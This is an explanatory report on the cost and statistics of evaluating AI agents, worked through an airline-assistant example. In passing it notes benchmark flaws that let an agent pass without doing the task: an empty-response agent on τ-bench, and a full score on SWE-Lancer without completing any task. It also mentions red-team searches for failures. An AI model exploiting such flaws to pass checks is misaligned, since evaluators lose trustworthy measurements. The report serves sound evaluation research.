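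These methods need access to a model's word probabilities or internal signals, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It splits a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. If 10% of prompts produce a reply longer than some limit, 10% of those exceed a higher limit, and 10% of those exceed a third, the probability of passing all three is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the prompts that came closest to the rare event. It estimated the chance of extremely long replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others, with as few as 200 prompts. But the prompts come from random numbers mapped to another model's vocabulary, so the results can be used to compare models but are not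 failure rates in use.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling beat extrapolation from a small model's internal values (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024). Liu, Didier and colleagues have since removed the need for a second, unsafe model (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026). Their program samples from the original model and uses more of its budget on unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure. Evaluators therefore don't have to make a capable model unsafe on purpose and then keep it from doing harm.

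### What an adversarial search can show

In an adversarial search, people or programs keep changing a request until the system fails. A failure found this way, like the red team's 12 improper refunds, shows that such failures are possible but not how often they occur.

Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find a failure that would never come up in practice, such as one that needs a long string of meaningless characters. It may also miss a common failure because it explores the wrong kind of input or stops too early. If the search generates only one reply per request, it will miss a request that has a 5% chance of producing the failure 95% of the time.

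A search can still establish a minimum failure rate if the evaluator knows how common the requests it finds are. If they make up 1 in 50,000 real requests and fail 40% of the time, the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 125,000. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the research lab Transluce has developed a related method that trains agents to write realistic prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour, and calculates a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs. A safety claim needs an upper limit, which neither calculation gives.

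For deliberate misuse, how often a request appeared in past conversations may matter less than whether a working attack exists. An attacker who finds one can repeat it and publish it, so a rare request can quickly become common. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that attackers do not adapt in this way.

### New tools and uses

All these methods start from requests that someone has collected, written or generated. Importance sampling requires every case that can fail in real use to have some chance of being selected for the tests, because weighting cannot correct for a case that can never be selected.

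Suppose the airline lets its assistant charge passengers' stored cards. The assistant had no such tool in last year's conversations, so the elicitation probability of a wrongful charge was zero for every request, and extrapolating from those results cannot forecast the new rate. The airline can replay the old requests with the new tool connected, which would reveal whether the assistant charges a card when a passenger only asks for a departure time. But the old conversations contain no requests to take payments, just as they contained no requests for hotels. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling to find rarer failures in future simulations, but they expect it to miss failures of this kind too.

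## Working out what the evaluation will cost

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests, and most of the methods for finding rarer failures also take thousands of runs. An evaluator can estimate the price of a plan before starting:

cost of one round = cases × runs per case × configurations × cost per run + grading

total cost = building the tests + human baseline + rounds × cost of one round.

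A configuration is one combination of model and scaffold. The human baseline measures how well people handle the same cases, and the evaluator needs it if the claim compares the system with people. Each update to the system requires another round of evaluation.

### What a run costs

The best-known public accounts of evaluation costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $55,000, and the 3 million failure-free tests needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in a million would cost about $5.5 million.

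Suppose the airline compares two models for its assistant on 500 cases, running each case five times with each model. A program checks the database after every run at negligible cost, and staff who cost $40 an hour also read one run in 20.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tests | 500 cases × 30 minutes | $10,000 |
| Human baseline | 100 cases × 15 minutes | $1,000 |
| Running the tests | 500 × 5 × 2 × $1.84 | $9,200 |
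| Grading | 250 runs × 10 minutes | $1,667 |
| First round | | $21,867 |
| Each later round | Running and grading only | $10,867 |

With an update every month, the airline pays for eleven later rounds and spends about $141,000 in the year. If staff had to read all 5,000 runs because no program could check the results, grading would cost about $33,000 a round, more than three times as much as running the tests.

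The airline's real price could be far from $1.84. The nearest match on the leaderboard is the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. An article on the AI company Hugging Face's website, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), lists costs from $0.31 to $180 for one agent to attempt all 50 of its tasks. At those rates, the airline's 5,000 runs would cost between $31 and $18,000. A small pilot with the airline's own assistant would give a better estimate. The pilot should run each case several times, because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' use of tokens and computing varied widely between runs of the same task.

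Prices also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues used token prices from 24 September 2025, when OpenAI's o3 cost 80% less than at release. Evaluations may not get cheaper as token prices fall, because newer agents may use more tokens. *EarlyEval*, published in September 2026, puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, at several hundred dollars for frontier models. A pass through a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models.

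The evaluator should budget for runs that turn out to be useless. After paying for their runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that one τ-bench scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, and they had to discard its results. They also found that one provider had switched to a new version of DeepSeek R1 without changing the model's name, so runs from before and after the switch were not comparable.

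Repairing a faulty test has the same effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports pass rates before and after repairs to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The average rate rose from 5.0% to 69.2% on one task and fell from 53.3% to 36.7% on another. Old scores on such tasks can't be compared with new ones. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the Terminal-Bench leaderboard listed 101 agents, each with five attempts at every task. If a repair affects 24 tasks, retesting all 101 agents on them takes 12,120 runs, which would cost about $22,000 at the HAL average.

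### Why evaluators repeat runs

The standard example of an agent that succeeds often but not dependably is GPT-4o in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested it on 115 tasks for an online shop, such as exchanging a lamp under the shop's rules. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of runs, but its chance of completing the same task eight times out of eight averaged below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been 2% (0.612⁸), so GPT-4o must have completed some tasks dependably and others rarely.

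The measure they introduced, written pass^k, is the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five runs, there are ten ways to pick three of those runs, and four of them leave out the failure. The estimated chance of three successes in a row is therefore 40%. Cubing the observed success rate gives 51%, but this method overestimates the chance on average when there are few runs.

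Newer agents show the same gap, but it is smaller and was measured over fewer runs. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models attempt 323 tasks three times each, in mock versions of a game platform, a music service and a meeting planner. A run passed only if it left the database in exactly the right state. These are the results for the four best models in July 2026.

| Model | Average success rate | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
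|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 83.0% | 57.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 84.3% | 50.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.1% | 80.5% | 52.3% |

Opus 4.8 beats Grok 4.5 on average, but Grok completes more tasks on all three attempts. Grok's lead there is only about five tasks, so it may be due to chance. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) includes a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The model got 54% of one group of 48 data-analysis tasks right at least once in three attempts, and 31% right every time. It failed every attempt at another group of 18 tasks, so repeating those mainly confirmed the first result.

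Repeating every task multiplies the cost of an evaluation. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs 507 business tasks 20 times each, which makes 10,140 runs per model. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests five models in four scaffolds, with three runs for each combination of task and condition. That comes to 20,160 runs in total, or 1,008 for each pairing of model and scaffold. Hugging Face calculates that running the whole of HAL eight times would cost about $320,000.

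Many evaluators therefore run each test only once. Kapoor and colleagues relied on single runs for most of their results because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, also runs each of its 12 agents once per task.

Running each case once can be the right choice if the aim is to estimate an average. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time, and half of the variance in its results comes from differences between cases. With 1,000 runs, an evaluator who uses 1,000 different cases gets a 95% margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Running 200 cases five times each gives a margin of 4.9 points, because repeats add no information about how the agent would do on other cases. But if each case takes half an hour to write, as in the airline's budget, the extra 800 cases cost $16,000, while all 1,000 runs cost $1,840.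 When cases are written by hand, it is therefore cheaper to repeat a small set than to write more, and repeats are necessary to support any claim about the agent's consistency.

### Research tasks, training and expert graders

Evaluation costs rise steeply when a task takes hours of work or computing. Hugging Face collected these figures in April 2026, converting GPU time to dollars at $1.50 or $2.50 an hour, depending on the chip.

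| Benchmark | What one evaluation includes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Research questions that require web browsing and files | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| The Well | Training one new type of model on 16 physics datasets | About $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 machine-learning papers | About $9,500 |

PaperBench shows how much the choice of grader can affect the cost of an evaluation. The agent's model calls cost $400 a paper, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, and 240 hours of GPU time add about $360. Grading with the small model o3-mini costs $66 a paper, or $1,320 in total. Grading with the larger o1 would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in total, which is about twice the cost of the agent's model calls.

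Human experts would have to check 8,316 criteria. If an expert cost $100 an hour and needed one minute for each criterion, grading would take 139 hours and cost about $13,900. One minute is probably too short for criteria that require reading code, and grading the next agent would cost the same amount again.

Some evaluations consist mostly of training. To evaluate a new type of model on The Well, a researcher trains it for 12 hours with each of five settings on each of 16 datasets. These 80 runs take 960 GPU-hours, 80 times as much computing as training the model once. MLE-Bench needs 1,800 GPU-hours because the agent gets 24 hours for each competition. Some such tests have smaller versions. *ResearchGym* (2026), in which agents try to improve on the methods in published papers, estimates its full cost at over $300 for model calls plus about $360 for GPU time.

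Human baselines can cost far more than the agent's runs. For RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, the evaluation organisation METR collected 71 attempts by experts, with a limit of eight hours each. At $100 an hour, that would be up to $56,800 in wages. One pass through the seven tasks by an agent takes $140 to $840 of GPU time, not counting the cost of model calls. But the evaluator can reuse the baseline for every later model as long as the tasks stay the same.

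### Higher spending and higher scores

On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to test Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold, where it succeeded on 40% of tasks, and $171 to test GPT-5 in another, where it succeeded on 42%. Each success cost about $13 with Claude Sonnet 4 and $1.36 with GPT-5. With one run of 300 tasks, a two-point gap could easily be chance, but the agent that cost nine times as much showed no visible advantage. Hugging Face reports that on the GAIA benchmark, one agent cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%.

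These comparisons change the model and the scaffold together, so they don't show which of the two wasted the money. A cleaner comparison changes only the reasoning setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. In 21 of 36 such comparisons, Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning left accuracy the same or lowered it. They overstate this result in the abstract, where they write that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs. Most of the scores come from single runs, so some of the small decreases are probably due to chance.

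Using more tokens tended to go with higher accuracy on six of the nine benchmarks. Paying more per token was less useful. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, cost $15 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for GPT-5. It offered the best accuracy for its price on only one benchmark.

A better scaffold can raise scores with fewer tool calls. Zheng and colleagues repeated their tests with a tool that let agents write short programs instead of calling each function separately. The average number of tool calls per task fell from 60 to 16, and all 11 models succeeded more often. Opus 4.8 improved most among the leading models, from 68.8% to 81.1%.

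### How much computing to allow an agent

The evaluator also has to decide when to stop an agent that has not finished its task. The usual limit is a token budget, which covers everything the model reads and writes during a run. A low limit saves money, but an agent that runs out of tokens may look incapable of a task it could have completed with a higher limit.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect with hacking exercises in 2026. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For the best models, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. In one simulated attack, which would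 take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

With the larger budget of 50 million tokens per run, running each of AISI's 71 hacking exercises five times could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. At GPT-5's September 2025 input price of $1.25 per million tokens, that would cost about $22,000, compared with $1,100 at 2.5 million tokens per run. Output tokens cost more, but many runs finish before reaching the limit.

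Raising the token budget does not help equally in every case. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than published evaluations usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
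| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the command-line and programming benchmarks are small because their usual budgets are already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it is based on only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

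Their scoring was also generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. These rules suit a test of hacking ability, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again. They would overstate how well the airline's assistant performs, because a passenger who receives a wrong refund has no correct answer to check it against.

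AISI now tests models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves new tasks when it gets more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues use a similar check on the success rate. If y(B) is the success rate within a budget of B tokens, the recent rate of improvement is

(y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

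in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a value below 1 as a sign that the curve has nearly levelled off. An agent that solves 60% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 62% within 10 million is still improving at 2/0.301 ≈ 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so its score at 10 million is a lower limit on what it can do.

The evaluator can measure success rates at several token budgets from the same runs by recording how many tokens the agent has used when it succeeds. This costs no more than testing the largest budget alone, although an agent that knows it has fewer tokens might plan its work differently.

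AISI's results are compatible with the finding that more reasoning often failed to help. For Anthropic's models, the high reasoning setting on HAL was 4,096 tokens, far less than a budget of millions of tokens that lets an agent try another approach when one fails.

The right token budget depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether a model could help a well-funded attacker, the evaluator should allow as many tokens as such an attacker could buy. The airline should use the same limit as its live assistant. If that assistant hands a passenger to a human after 200,000 tokens, the evaluation should count a refund as a failure when the assistant would need 2 million tokens to work it out.

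### Who can afford independent tests

Hugging Face argues that these prices exclude many of those who might check a developer's claims, including academics, journalists and government safety institutes. Comparing six agents on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost about $171,000. A single GAIA evaluation can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

The usual reply is that evaluation is still cheap compared with training. Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million. Running the entire leaderboard eight times, with nine models, would add 0.3% to 0.6% to that. This is a good argument that developers can afford to test their own models more thoroughly, but it does not help a university group, which has neither the training budget nor the income from selling the model.

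Evaluation was already expensive in 2022. Hugging Face estimates that HELM, a large evaluation of 30 language models that year, cost about $100,000, or $3,300 a model. HAL's first results cost about $4,400 a model. Researchers later found they could shorten HELM drastically and still rank the models in nearly the same order, but this has proved much harder with agent evaluations.

Some outside groups get help from the companies whose models they test. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues credits to run its models, and OpenAI and Google did the same for Rabanser and colleagues. There is no sign that the credits affected the results, and both groups reported unflattering findings. But a company can stop giving credits, so evaluators who depend on them have a reason to avoid a dispute. Evaluators cannot buy some kinds of access. AISI could test an early version of Claude Mythos Preview only because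 Anthropic provided it.

Hugging Face recommends that evaluators publish complete records of their runs in a common format, so that others do not have to pay for the same tests again. A university group could then study an agent's failures without paying for any runs. Shared records are less useful to a regulator who doubts a developer's results, because checking those results independently requires paying for new runs.

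## Reducing the cost and knowing what is lost

An evaluator who cannot afford the whole plan can run fewer cases, stop early, grade more cheaply or reuse results that someone else has paid for. These all save money, but they do not all support the same claims.

Suppose the airline compares ten assistants on 3,000 cases, and one of them sends the refund to the wrong card in three cases that the other nine pass. These failures lower its score by 0.1 percentage points, so unless another assistant's score is that close, the ranking is the same without them. A random subset of 100 cases leaves out all three about 90% of the time. A subset limited to cases that 30% to 70% of the assistants pass always leaves them out. Even if the subset ranks all ten assistants correctly, the airline will probably not discover a failure that occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases.

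### Asking fewer questions

Item response theory comes from the design of standardised exams. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the same set of results. In a common version, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − β))).

Here β is the question's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Evaluators estimate both from the results of earlier models. With α = 1, two questions for the airline's assistant might look like this.

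| Question | Difficulty β | Weaker assistant (θ = 0) | Stronger assistant (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the date on a flexible ticket | −3 | 95% | 99% |
| Refund a partly used ticket | 1 | 27% | 73% |

The refund question separates the two assistants far better. When α = 1, the information one answer gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and this is highest when p is 50%. For an assistant with ability 1, it is 0.25 for the refund question and 0.018 for the date question, so one refund question gives about as much information as 14 date questions.

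The evaluator can also use the theory to estimate results for questions that the assistant never answered. Suppose a benchmark has 50 refund questions and 50 date-change questions, and an assistant is given only 20 of the refund questions and passes 10. Its estimated ability is 1, which implies a 98% success rate on date changes. Its estimated score on the whole benchmark is (10 + 30 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.98)/100 = 74%. If a faulty update has made the assistant fail every date change, the estimate is still 74%, but the true score is about 25%.

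Early work on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks reported large savings in computing. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) proposed Flash-HELM, a method for placing a new model in HELM's ranking. It tests the model on 20 examples, then 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all of them, but stops once the model clearly doesn't belong near the top. For seven newly added models, the method gave nearly the same ranks as the full benchmark with up to 200 times less computing.

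The saving came from using fewer examples of each kind. Dropping whole subject areas made the ranking much less reliable. Neighboring models in the ranking often swapped places even when Perlitz and colleagues used every example, so neither version of the benchmark could show which of two similar models was better.

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used item response theory to cut MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from about 14,000 questions to 100. They grouped questions with similar difficulty and discrimination, picked one from each group, and weighted it by the group's size. They then combined the weighted score with a prediction for the remaining questions. The average error in estimating the score on the full test was about 2 percentage points.

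Most of this 140-fold saving comes from accepting a less precise score. For a model with 70% accuracy, 100 random questions give an average error of about 3.7 points, and about 330 would reduce it to 2. Choosing the questions carefully therefore cuts the number needed by a factor of about 3.

### Whether the subsets work for new models

Polo and colleagues found that their method also worked on the newest models in their data, but warned that a rapid rise in ability could cause larger errors. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested this in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), using 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method estimated a new model's full score from its answers to only 50 questions. In one test, the new models came from the same pool as the models used to fit the methods. In the other, the researchers fitted the methods to the weakest half of the models and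 tested them on the strongest 30%.

| Method | Average error for similar models (points) | Average error for stronger models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method that worked best for similar models was nearly three times worse than a plain random sample for stronger ones. The tinyBenchmarks method lost its advantage over the random sample for stronger models but was not much worse. The last method predicts the new model's result on every question, then corrects for the average error of its predictions on the questions the model did answer. Even for stronger models, it beat the random sample on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though not by much.

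Zhang and colleagues also write that a random sample twice as large beats every method. This is true for stronger models (an error of 3.1 points compared with 4.0), and evaluators usually want to test models that are better than the last ones. The paper says it is true for similar models too, but its averages do not support this, since 100 random questions gave an error of 3.3 points and the best method gave 2.7 with 50.

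Later work also gives little reason to trust scores from selected questions. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), subsets chosen by item response theory ranked models almost as the full benchmarks did, with a typical correlation of 0.97. But on MMLU they overstated accuracy by about 8 points, and by about 10 for models not used in the fitting. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that neither of its two selection methods reliably beat random choice, even for recovering the ranking.

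Fitting these methods can also require earlier results from many models. According to *Scales++* (2025), tinyBenchmarks relied on results from 319 models, and another method, metabench, on more than 5,000. An airline with its own private test set would not have results from nearly that many models.

A developer may need less data if it only wants to follow one assistant through successive versions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 test runs of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The full test had 519 questions and took about three hours. The study fitted each method of shortening the test to the first 287 runs and tested it on the later ones. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.79 points for a random sample, 1.40 for a fixed subset spread evenly over the range of difficulty, and 1.03 for the best adaptive method, which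 chose each question based on the previous answers. A subset based on a single day's 14 runs did about as well as one based on four weeks of runs.

She and Lin deployed the fixed subset, although it was less accurate. Its questions can run in parallel, and developers can compare versions question by question. It also worked for five other families of agents without refitting.

They also tried reusing old results for questions that the agent had consistently passed or failed. With about two thirds of the questions run, this method ranked versions more accurately than a random sample did (a correlation of 0.992 compared with 0.983), but estimated the score less accurately (an error of 1.54 points compared with 0.93). The method is poor at finding new faults because it assumes that the agent still passes the questions it used to pass.

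She and Lin acknowledge that they did not measure how often a partial test misses a regression (something an update has broken). If an update breaks the answer to one of the 519 questions at random, a subset of 200 leaves that question out 61% of the time.

### Choosing agent tasks of middling difficulty

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts have passed, because these tasks give the most information. By the same p(1 − p) formula, a task with a 50% pass rate gives about five times as much information as one with a 95% pass rate. On seven benchmarks, this filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making the tests 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. Hugging Face gives the saving as a factor of 2 to 3.5.

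Agent rankings from the filtered tests closely matched the full rankings, with an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.95, even for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. Predicted scores were much less reliable. The best predictions from any selection method in the study explained 90% of the variation in full scores for agents with familiar scaffolds, but 65% for agents with unfamiliar ones. The paper advises against using the filter for claims about absolute ability.

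The filter needs full results from at least five to ten agents, and it fails when a benchmark has few tasks of medium difficulty. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, only 4 of 65 tasks qualified. A large jump in ability can also make most of the chosen tasks too easy, and the evaluator then has to run the full benchmark again.

Agent tests compress much less than MMLU for several reasons. They start smaller, with 45 to 307 tasks in this study, so a 140-fold cut would leave two tasks at most. Their tasks are also less alike. Clustering works when passing one task predicts passing many others, but the average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. A different scaffold can also change which tasks an agent passes.

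Random variation between runs also limits the savings. If two agents succeed in 45% and 55% of runs on the chosen tasks, and each run is independent, the evaluator needs about 390 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On the airline part of τ-bench, which the filter cuts from 50 tasks to 28, each agent would have to run every task about 14 times. The filter also doesn't shorten individual runs. When each result requires training a model, as on The Well, Hugging Face knows of no general method for reducing the cost.

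### Stopping early and sampling adaptively

Early stopping is simplest when one failure is enough to reject a system. An evaluator who requires 3,000 tests without a failure can stop at the first failure, which comes after about 100 tests on average if the system fails 1 time in 100. A system that passes still needs all 3,000 tests.

Stopping early to estimate an average is harder, because an evaluator who checks the result after every test has many chances to stop at a misleading one. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows for this with wider margins. The evaluator chooses an acceptable error, such as 1 percentage point, and an acceptable probability of being wrong, such as 5%. The method then has at least a 95% chance that every interval it reports along the way contains the true average. If the questions run out before the interval is narrow enough, the evaluator learns that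 the test set is too small.

After a few initial tests, the method repeats four steps.

1. It divides the questions into groups, using the results so far and the similarity of the questions' wording.
2. It calculates the average result and the margin of error for each group.
3. It finds the group where one more test would reduce the overall uncertainty most.
4. It runs a new question from that group, and stops once the overall margin is no larger than ε.

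Grouping helps because results vary less within a group. Suppose an assistant passes 98% of simple requests and 20% of difficult ones, and the test set contains equal numbers of each. The variance of a single result is 0.242 over the whole set but averages 0.090 within the groups. An evaluator who knew the groups in advance would need about 37% as many tests for the same precision. Testing the difficult requests more often would reduce that number further. Cer-Eval has to discover the groups during testing, so it saves fewer tests.

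Wang and colleagues compared their method, Cer-Eval, with running every question on GPT-4o. When they accepted a margin 1.5 times as wide as the full test's, Cer-Eval needed 30% to 40% fewer questions on MMLU and the mathematics benchmark MATH, and 10% fewer on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of written answers. At the full test's margin, it needed 5% to 10% fewer questions on MMLU and MATH.

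The larger savings are less impressive than they look. The margin of error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so by the formula that Wang and colleagues use for the full test, a margin 1.5 times as wide needs only 1/1.5² ≈ 44% of the questions. An evaluator who chose that margin beforehand could skip the other 56% without an adaptive method. Cer-Eval is more useful when evaluators don't know in advance how precise the answer must be, for example when they want to know whether accuracy is above or below 50%.

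It also works poorly for rare failures. After 3,000 tests without a failure, with all the questions in one group, its formula gives a margin of about 3 percentage points, while the zero-failure bound gives 0.1 percentage points. Its guarantee also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the real task, and the evaluator still has to show that they are.

### Letting a model grade and checking a sample

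Having staff read all 5,000 runs in one round of the airline's evaluation would cost about $33,000 in staff time. A model can grade them for much less, but its grades may be biased. Zhang and colleagues note, for example, that model graders tend to rate models similar to themselves more highly.

The airline can measure and correct the average bias by having staff grade a random sample as well. The calculation is the one behind the corrected predictions in Zhang and colleagues' test, in a simpler form:

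corrected rate = model's rate on all runs + (staff's rate − model's rate) on the checked runs.

Suppose the model marks 5% of all 5,000 runs as failures. Staff read 500 of them at random, which costs about $3,300, and mark 40 as failures (8%), while the model marked 30 of the same runs (6%). Adding the difference of 2 percentage points to the model's 5% gives a corrected failure rate of 7%.

How much this improves on the staff's sample alone depends on how often the model and staff agree. If staff found 14 failures that the model missed and rejected 4 that the model reported, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the 500 staff verdicts alone. Adding the model's grades then reduces the margin of error about as much as having staff read another 450 runs. An airline comparing two assistants should check a sample from each, since the model's grades may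 be biased towards one.

If the assistant makes a serious error in 1 of 1,000 runs, 500 randomly chosen runs have a 61% chance of containing none. The check would then not show whether the grader can recognise the error. Staff can test that by giving the grader runs in which they have planted the error.

### Sharing full results

Evaluators can avoid the whole cost of running a test by reusing someone else's runs, provided they can tell how those runs were produced. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B. The difference came from the software that ran the test.

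Their project provides a common format for evaluation records. Each record includes who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. An optional second file holds the individual prompts, answers and scores, including an agent's tool calls. Programs convert the logs of three widely used testing tools into this format. By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. When two records conflict, the project keeps both.

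The optional file is more useful for saving money because it contains individual results. A later evaluator can use them to choose a subset of questions or fit an item response theory model without running the earlier models again. An average score isn't enough for either task because it doesn't show which questions a model failed. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a way to predict scores even when the earlier models answered different questions.

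Batzner and colleagues accept records with missing settings to attract contributions, so some records will lack the information needed for a fair comparison. Publishing prompts and answers also makes it easier for them to enter later models' training data, which would inflate those models' scores. The records also won't include results for the airline's own assistant and fare rules.

### Matching the saving to the claim

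| Method | Saving | Claim it preserves | Claim it weakens or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-HELM | Up to 200 times less computing | Approximate rank, with more precision near the top | Exact rank of weaker models |
| tinyBenchmarks | 140 times fewer questions on MMLU | Average score of models like earlier ones | Score of much stronger or unusual models |
| Agent tasks of middling difficulty | 1.8 to 3.3 times fewer tasks | Ranking of agents | Absolute success rate, and faults in easy tasks |
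| Cer-Eval | 5% to 40% fewer questions | Average score within a chosen margin | Failure rates far below that margin |
| Model grader with a checked sample | 90% of staff time in the airline example | Average failure rate | Rate of rare errors that the grader may miss |
| Shared records | The full cost of repeated runs | The original result, under its recorded settings | Independent confirmation, and results for new cases |

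The airline can use different tests for different claims. Running all 500 of its cases in each of the eleven later rounds would cost about $120,000. It could instead run 200 cases in eight of the rounds and all 500 in the other three, since She and Lin recommend running the whole benchmark from time to time to check the subset. That would cost about $67,000 and save about $52,000. To show in each round that wrong refunds occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, however, the airline also needs 3,000 runs on separate cases with no wrong refunds. At $1.84 a run, those add about $61,000 over the eleven rounds, before the cost of writing the cases.

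## Separating the effects of test, data, model, software, user and setting

Suppose one of the airline's 3,000 runs ends in a wrong refund. The cause may be the assistant, the request, the setting or an error in the test itself. Failure attribution means identifying which component, step or condition caused a failure. The evaluator should check the test first, because this often takes only a careful reading of the run, and if the test is wrong, looking for other causes is pointless. The evaluator should then change one thing at a time, such as the model, the scaffold or the wording of the request. Tracing a fault to the training data usually comes last because it takes the most resources.

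### Checking the test first

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged booking. An agent that does nothing therefore produces the same outcome as one that reads the rules and refuses.

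Zhu and colleagues set two requirements for a sound test. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means a pass from the grader shows that the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its test inputs missed many errors.

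Testers would catch many such flaws with little effort by running a reference solution, which should pass every task, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task. If the agent that does nothing passes 40 of the airline's 500 cases because the correct result is an unchanged booking, the airline could also require the assistant to tell the passenger why the change is impossible.

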